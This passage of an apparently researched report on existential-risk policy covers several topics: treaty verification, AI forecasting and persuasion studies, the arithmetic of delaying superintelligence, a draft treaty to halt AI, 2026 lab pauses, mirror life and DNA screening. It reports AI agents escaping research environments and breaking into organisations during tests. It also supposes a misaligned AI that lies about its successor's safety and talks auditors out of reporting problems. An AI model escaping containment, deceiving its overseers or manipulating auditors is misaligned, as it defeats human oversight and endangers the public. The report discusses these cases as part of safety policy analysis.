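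The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to take part. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Large chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there took action.

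The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally in charge of the treaty, yet after signing it secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the leak only in 1992.

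| | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| How outsiders can detect cheating | Air samples reveal it | Difficult, because much of the equipment also makes vaccines |
| Official checks | Countries report production, which scientists can compare with the atmosphere | No routine inspections |
| What a cheat gains | Cheaper chemicals | A secret weapon |
| What a cheat risks | Loss of trade and of funding | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto |

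Soviet leaders knew what biological weapons could do, and they wanted them, but they may have known less about their rivals. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, said he had believed that the United States was secretly doing the same. Reliable inspections might have removed that excuse for the programme.

It's hard to say how much of the difference is due to verification, since the ozone treaty was easier to keep in almost every way, and spray cans matter less to a state than its security. Countries negotiated for years over an inspection system for the weapons treaty, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets. Shulman and Thornley recommend giving the treaty's small support body more staff and money, and the power to investigate suspected violations.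 Ord would raise its budget to $80 million a year.

### AI tools for knowledge and coordination

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose using AI to improve collective decisions. Tools for knowledge would help people see what is coming and what to do about it, through forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and assistants that help officials make sense of a fast-moving crisis, for example. Tools for coordination would help groups with different goals reach a deal and keep it. An AI negotiator could search a huge range of possible agreements for one that every side prefers to no deal, and might learn what each side would accept without revealing it to the others.

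Another coordination tool, an AI arms inspector, could help address the American objection of 2001. It could examine a laboratory, report only whether it had found a violation, and keep everything else secret. Both sides would have to trust the software, which may be hard if one of them wrote it. The inspector also couldn't examine a laboratory that a government had kept hidden.

Companies will eventually build many of these tools because customers will pay for them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades, but they think a few months is often possible, and sometimes years when commercial demand is weak. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months could decide which of two technologies comes first. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus arrives in month 24, and a system that can detect the outbreak in time arrives in month 27.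 If the chance of a disastrous attack is 1% in each undefended month, the three-month gap adds a risk of about 3%, which building the detector three months sooner would avoid.

People could speed up the development and adoption of an AI tool by collecting training data, writing tests of how well it works, persuading AI companies to give it computing power, or making it easier for institutions to adopt. One group can do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually needs broad agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools. They report no trials, so their case depends on how well the tools work in practice.

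### How well does AI forecast?

The best evidence so far comes from forecasting. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI systems, or bots, with its professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions on subjects from car sales to elections. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for the latest tournament and earlier ones. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means the humans did better.

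| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots almost caught up within a year. Individual professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring, and in the summer they still took the top four. Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08 because the weaker ones lowered the average.

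In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. It adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that the contest covers only four months.

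The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reports that, in July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems on another test was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It plans a new round with them in autumn 2026.

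Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the human baseline is old. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy betting markets. On this test, an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see.

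Dominus (2026) looked at that problem in more detail. By August, the test had covered 527 forecasters, human and AI. Among those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat the price either. A system that mostly repeats prices would be little help with a new technology that no prediction market covers.

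However, AI forecasts are far cheaper than human ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked one AI system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read and cited 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. A second system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, though their agreement doesn't show that they are right. At $8 per forecast, a health ministry could ask about hundreds of possible outbreaks and update the answers every day.

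### Can AI help people agree?

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published trials of an AI system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the statement predicted to be most popular, and the system revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

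In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 people with opposing views on gun control for online chats. In some pairs, an AI suggested more considerate wording to one person before they sent each message. The other person rated these conversations more highly, but neither side's views on gun control changed much.

These results are useful for public debate, but they are much weaker evidence about rival governments, which may lie about what they want and lose something real if they compromise. Producing a statement that everyone in a group likes is only the third of the four steps. The trials did not test whether an AI-assisted agreement would hold once someone had a reason to break it.

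### AI also persuades

An AI that can explain a danger clearly can also argue for ignoring it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

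The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. After eight hours of coaching in which they could study the AI's methods, 43 of the debaters tried again, and the AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points. No individual human persuader demonstrably outperformed the AI.

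The researchers also made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, which eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted how far people would change their minds. Accuracy made little difference. People who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

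In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The extra donations did not carry over to a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants had also agreed to take part in long text conversations, which most voters would not do. Still, a small lasting change could decide a close vote, many political decisions need support for only a few weeks, and a campaign could repeat the conversation.

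Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich organisations may get the best systems first, and AI companies could decide which positions their systems will argue for even if everyone has access. A misaligned AI might also persuade its auditors not to report a problem. But cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with large ones, and citizens might learn more from an accurate AI than from current political advertising. These benefits depend on someone keeping the AI accurate, because its audience cannot be relied on to notice errors.

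### Reckless users and ignored advice

Tools for knowledge and coordination help whoever has them. A general planning a coup could ask a forecasting system which army units would obey him, and use a negotiating system to find terms his fellow plotters would accept. Forethought accepts that some coordination tools could help small groups take and keep power. It is particularly worried about tools that make promises binding, because someone could use them to make a credible threat, or people could commit to a permanent arrangement before they were wise enough to choose well.

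Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so refusing to work on them would at most delay their misuse. Careful developers can still choose which ones to develop sooner. Tools for verifying treaties help countries that want to prove they are keeping an agreement, and are little use to conspirators. Forecasting tools are harder to restrict to good uses, but they may do less harm if courts, legislatures and journalists get them as early as presidents and generals do.

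A different objection is that good advice often changes nothing. Alexander points out that governments already keep policies that hardly any expert supports, so adding an AI expert may not matter. People with AI on their phones still repeat claims that the AI would tell them are false. Alexander himself discounted the forecasts of two AI systems, which put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and decided that the question was outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, since nobody has tested them on events like that, but people can use the same reason to dismiss any forecast they dislike.

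His more hopeful argument is that trust could build up over years if AI forecasters make some very good public predictions. AI companies also have recognisable brands, which most human superforecasters lack. Trusted forecasts might help when officials are unsure what to do, but they would not have stopped the Soviet weapons programme, whose leaders did not lack advice. Where incentives are the problem, AI would have to help by making cheating easier to detect or a fairer deal easier to find.

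### When advice becomes control

Improving collective decisions becomes less of an alternative to relying on aligned AI as people use AI for more of the four steps, even though they keep the power to choose. A government might let AI detect an outbreak, estimate the danger, draft an agreement with its neighbours and check that they comply. If its officials could no longer judge the AI's advice, the quality of their decisions would depend mostly on whether the AI was aligned.

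Present-day tools are easier to trust because people can check much of their work. For example, people can score a forecast about next month's elections or reject a draft treaty they dislike. These tools could therefore help before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. This approach overlaps with Carlsmith's plan to use AI to make AI safer.

A track record of accurate forecasts is less reassuring when the system is more capable. An AI that wanted its developers to build an unsafe successor could honestly answer a thousand questions about elections, interest rates and outbreaks, and lie only when they asked whether the successor was safe.

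## Does delaying or reordering technologies lower total risk?

If nobody can trust an AI's answer about whether its successor is safe, one response is to build the successor later. Researchers would gain time to make it safe, but people would be exposed for longer to the dangers that an aligned superintelligence might have removed. Stephen McAleese set out this trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

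### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and an aligned superintelligence would end every other existential risk at once. Launching today gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. If developers wait ten years and other existential risks total 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 99% chance of surviving until the launch. The delay raises the overall chance of survival only if it cuts the AI risk below about 9.1%. The table repeats this invented example with other hazard rates.

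| Other hazards per year | Chance of surviving the ten years | Delay pays if AI risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 99.97% | 9.97% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.1% | 89.5% | No level is low enough |

The first row uses McAleese's figure, taken from Ord's estimates, for risks that accumulate steadily, such as nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. That reduction is more than 300 times the yearly risk from the steady hazards, so if those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait for centuries before building a superintelligence.

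New technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Again using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He thought that building superintelligence sooner might reduce total risk if these other dangers turned out to be larger than the danger from AI. But spread evenly over a century, 8% is only about 0.08% a year, so an extra year of research that removed a full percentage point of risk would still remove far more than the delay added. Delay would increase total risk if most of the 8% fell within a few years, or if alignment research were less than a tenth as productive as he guessed. He calls both of his guesses very uncertain, and the first years of research may well achieve more than later ones.

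The example also assumes that aligned AI removes all the other hazards. If it removed only half of them, waiting would add less risk, because people would face the other half in any case. With other hazards at 1% a year, the AI risk would have to fall only to about 5%, instead of 0.5%, for waiting to lower total risk. Someone who doubts that aligned AI would end the acute risk period therefore has less reason to rush to develop it.

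### When to stop waiting

*a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a rule for maximising humanity's chance of survival. Under this rule, humanity should keep delaying the launch of AGI as long as another year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than other hazards lower the chance of surviving until launch.

Suppose the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, while other hazards run at 0.1% a year. The rule then implies launching when the AI risk reaches about 1%, after roughly 22 years. Waiting that long raises the overall chance of survival from 90% to about 97%. If other hazards never fall to zero, the rule also implies launching eventually, however dangerous the system is, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out.

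A government may count hazards differently. If it feared a nuclear attack and put the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, then under the same rule it would launch AI after only about a year, when the AI risk was still about 9%. That would be sensible by the government's own standards, but the risk would be much larger than is good for humanity.

This difference can make safety research backfire. Suppose a careful laboratory publishes a technique that cuts the AI risk from 12% to 8%. The frightened government would have held back at 12%, but it launches at 8%. If the laboratory had kept the technique secret, it might have had time to reduce the risk to 1%. The argument works only if the government would have held back at 12%, and rivals who believe they are in a race may not hold back.

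### Whose interests count

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today, and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would therefore lengthen the average life if the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

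The 97% limit comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and Bostrom does not offer it as an acceptable risk. It also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. When people can choose a launch date, waiting often makes sense. The table shows the waiting times that Bostrom calculates as best for several starting risks.

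| AI risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current value | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

People should wait longest when safety work is slow but still useful. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting has little benefit.

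With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's calculation favors a delay of eight months. The survival rule in the previous section, with other hazards at 0.1% a year, favors about 29 years. Most of the gap comes from the risk of dying while waiting. Someone with 40 years left faces a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%, mostly from age and disease, which is 25 times the assumed yearly risk to humanity. A person who cares only about living longer should therefore accept an AI risk of nearly 19%, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival should accept about 1%, so the two could disagree about when to launch AI even if they agreed on every fact about it.

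People alive today would also disagree about the best launch date. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, and that the old and sick may not live to see a late one. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore tends to bring the best date forward. If living much beyond 70 added little to a person's life, the best date would be considerably later, because the young would be risking decades they can already expect. Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

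Bostrom's more detailed model supports moving quickly until AGI is ready to deploy and then pausing. He expects safety work to speed up at that point because researchers can study the real system. In one version, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the starting risk is 20%, the best pause lasts about 16 months. The pause helps only if developers can keep the finished system from escaping or being stolen and competition does not force them to release it.

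In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is 58 and would gain from an early launch if it went well. Bostrom says his calculations do not imply any particular policy. He cites his 2003 work, which found that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk.

### Changing the order

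People can ask which technologies should arrive before superintelligence, as well as when superintelligence should arrive. Suppose a new biotechnology carries a 5% risk when it first spreads, superintelligence carries a 10% risk, and an aligned superintelligence would make the biotechnology safe. The total risk is 14.5% if the biotechnology comes first and 10% if superintelligence does. But McAleese points out that hurrying superintelligence leaves less time to align it. In this example, rushing superintelligence so that it comes first lowers the total risk only if the AI risk stays below 14.5%. Delaying the biotechnology would achieve the same order without the rush.

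Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom proposed the idea, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which describes three kinds of technology that funders could bring forward. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less risky, as better containment does for a laboratory. Defensive technologies protect people from a dangerous technology without changing it, as a vaccine does. Substitutes provide the same benefit in a less dangerous way, as solar power does for coal.

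Developing protective technologies first requires less certainty than a ban. Even a funder who doesn't know whether a line of virus research will end in disaster can see that it would be better to have good vaccines before the research spreads. This approach also doesn't have to stop anyone, since money and talent can move towards the protective work. However, a head start is only useful if people put the protection in place, which for a vaccine requires factories that can produce it.

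Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, named a similar idea "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants faster progress on defences against disease, cyberattacks and false information, and on infrastructure that can survive a war or a disaster. He prefers defences that people can use without submitting to a central authority, because he fears that a government powerful enough to stop every dangerous inventor would itself become a danger.

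Buterin thinks defences alone may not be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. To keep running, large AI machines would need weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover all machines or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off only their rivals' machines.

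### Can people separate protection from danger?

Differential development works best when a technology helps defenders far more than attackers. A good mask is one example, since a terrorist gains little from it. Software security research is less one-sided because a newly found flaw can be exploited as well as fixed. During its September 2026 pause, described below, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI reported the flaws so that the software's maintainers could fix them. 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* reports that one was in Brotli, a common data compression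 tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's machines.

The same skill therefore served both attack and defence, and the result depended on who used it first and how quickly organisations installed the fix. A defender who finds a flaw has to wait for thousands of organisations to update their systems, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't updated. Giving defenders early access to such AI can help, but only until attackers have it too.

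It is also hard to tell whether alignment research raises or lowers total risk. Nielsen's example of training on human feedback suggests that safety work can speed up the AI race. If fear of accidents was holding a developer back, a safety technique can lead it to launch a dangerous system sooner.

In the *Summary* of its 2025 paper on AI governance, MIRI doubts that defensive acceleration could keep up with misuse, because it expects AI to make biological weapons easier to produce than to defend against. MIRI also argues that faster defences do nothing about losing control of AI. This second claim is too strong, since secure software would give a rogue AI fewer computers to take over. But better security might not stop a superintelligence, which could find methods of attack that nobody had prepared for.

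Although no clean line separates protective technology from dangerous technology, funders can compare projects by how much each would help an attacker and how soon defenders could use it. Masks and outbreak monitoring score well on both. A tool that automatically finds software flaws scores well only if repairs follow quickly, and a general improvement in AI reasoning scores badly no matter how many defensive uses its developers can list.

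### A draft agreement to halt

Researchers at MIRI concluded that differential development would not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and a mix of incentives and pressure would bring in other countries.

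The treaty's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. It would ban training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring, and below 10<sup>22</sup> they could train models without restriction. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

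A cap on training would not stay effective by itself, because better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years, developers could match a model trained at the cap with about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, too few to need approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines monitoring. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop dangerous AI from eventually running on ordinary computers.

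Verification would start with the chips. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would follow new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips to check whether the owners were running an old model or training a new one. Governments would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work.

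MIRI admits that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could leak secrets. MIRI also accepts that the political will for the treaty does not exist. For that reason, it suggests first building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that governments would need to halt AI, even if they have not agreed to use the switch.

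### Objections to a halt

Rivals may continue development during a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore think the treaty must be enforced in every country, first through export controls and sanctions and, if these failed, through stronger measures to disrupt a project. Such enforcement could start a war. They reply that leaders who believed a rival's superintelligence might kill everyone, including the rival, would want to stop it with or without a treaty.

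A government might also hide a project from inspectors. Large AI projects are easier to find than small laboratories because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues want an agreement soon, partly because they think governments may build large secret facilities as they come to see how much AI matters. They believe such facilities probably did not exist in 2025.

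The third problem is that companies could keep making better chips during a halt, leaving more computing power for whoever trained the next model. If the stock of computing power doubled every year, the first training run after a ten-year halt could be about a thousand times larger than the last one before it. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively in a world that had no experience with intermediate systems. A ban on research would slow the improvement of methods, and monitoring would show where the chips were, but neither would shrink the stock. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and chip factories. That might force a country that broke the agreement to spend ten years or more rebuilding, but they judged it less politically realistic. Governments could reduce the sudden jump by lifting the limit in small steps.

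Enforcing the treaty could also help a dictator, because it would concentrate AI hardware in a few places and have governments watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They propose limiting the inspectors' powers and putting the inspectors under several governments at once. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey the people who build it. If it is decades away, the surveillance would start long before the danger that justifies it.

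Bostrom lists some less obvious ways for a pause to fail. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security might move the work into the military, with less oversight. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban on a technology that could have saved many lives.

Bostrom and MIRI also disagree about when a pause would be most useful. Bostrom wants most of it to come after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop earlier, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as AI training. Bostrom's timing gets more safety research out of each month if developers can safely contain a finished AGI, but the pause comes too late if they can't.

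### Restraint in 2026

Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some evidence about containment. In July, agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had suspended some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

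In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. OpenAI restricted internet access, repaired the flaws its agents had found and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls, and 24.kg reported that the groups had not yet confirmed that OpenAI had fixed them all.

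OpenAI stopped expensive work when it found a specific problem, which some sceptics had thought a leading company would never do. But it decided for itself when to stop and restart, and the pause didn't cover its products. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that the company released another model four days after announcing the pause. If a year of alignment work removes one percentage point of risk, as McAleese guesses, 11 days of it would remove about 0.03 points. The security repairs may have been worth much more than that, but they make a laboratory safer without showing how to align a superintelligence.

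Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real organisations during tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Neither company could deliver the other two proposals alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

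On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies had signed a White House accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors may find problems that a company has missed or ignored, but the accord does not limit how fast the companies may advance.

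A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing writes "AI". In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between Trump and President Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but said they would go on competing.

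A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, and shared testing methods would help if the two governments ever negotiated limits. So far they have agreed only to talk, while the draft treaty would require them to cap training, count chips and admit inspectors. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

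### Mirror life

OpenAI's pauses began after its systems had escaped, but biologists have tried to stop a dangerous technology, mirror bacteria, before it exists. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that keep normal bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

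In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates and people who had hoped to build mirror cells, published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would need a large investment, but that a release could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They wanted laboratories not to try to make the bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that the danger was not real. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

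In 2025, scientists, funders and officials discussed mirror cells at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating them. The recommendations are not binding. A more difficult argument began over how far the permitted work should go. Some researchers want to build a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, because it could produce mirror drugs cheaply. It would also be a major step towards a mirror cell, so others want research to stop before that point.

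Mirror life was an unusually easy case for restraint. Few laboratories had the skills, no company was earning money from mirror bacteria, and no army was known to want them. Most of the medical benefit would come from molecules that researchers could make in other ways. None of these conditions holds for superintelligence. Its developers expect to earn enormous sums, governments fear falling behind, and each step towards it is useful in itself. Even with mirror life, researchers have given up little so far, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now anyway. Restraint will be harder if mirror ribosomes start producing valuable drugs and the remaining steps to a living cell become cheap.

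## Which measures lower biological risk, and by how much?

Biologists could agree not to create mirror bacteria because almost nobody needed them. But thousands of laboratories study and modify ordinary viruses and bacteria to develop vaccines and treatments, and no government is likely to ban that work. Governments can instead make the tools harder to misuse and prepare to contain an outbreak if somebody does misuse them.

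### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order stretches of DNA online from companies that make them. In 2002, scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which suggested that a terrorist might be able to make a virus without having a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily.

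A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and, if something looks wrong, asks what the DNA is for. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of smallpox, whose genetic sequence is public. Anyone can copy part of the sequence, but somebody still has to make the DNA. Screening therefore appeals to people who worry about AI, which may spread the knowledge needed to design a pathogen but can't supply the physical material.

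Screening mostly stops people who depend on outside suppliers. It does little against a state that makes its own DNA or a thief who takes a pathogen from a laboratory. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports a further point from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Screening also relies on databases of known threats, and Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles a known threat.

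Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screened, and 90% of those would catch a given order, screening would stop 72% of dangerous buyers who picked a supplier at random. It would stop far fewer of those who knew which suppliers were careless, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies and public statements to leave buyers unsure.

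### Screening law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House made screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders a condition of federal life-science research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with this funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

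The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a laboratory. The machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, except during some limited offline use. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

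The previous framework, from 2024, largely let suppliers vouch for themselves, so the tests and penalties are an improvement. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Gronvall worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. NIST may not get enough money to carry out its role, and a later president could revise the whole policy.

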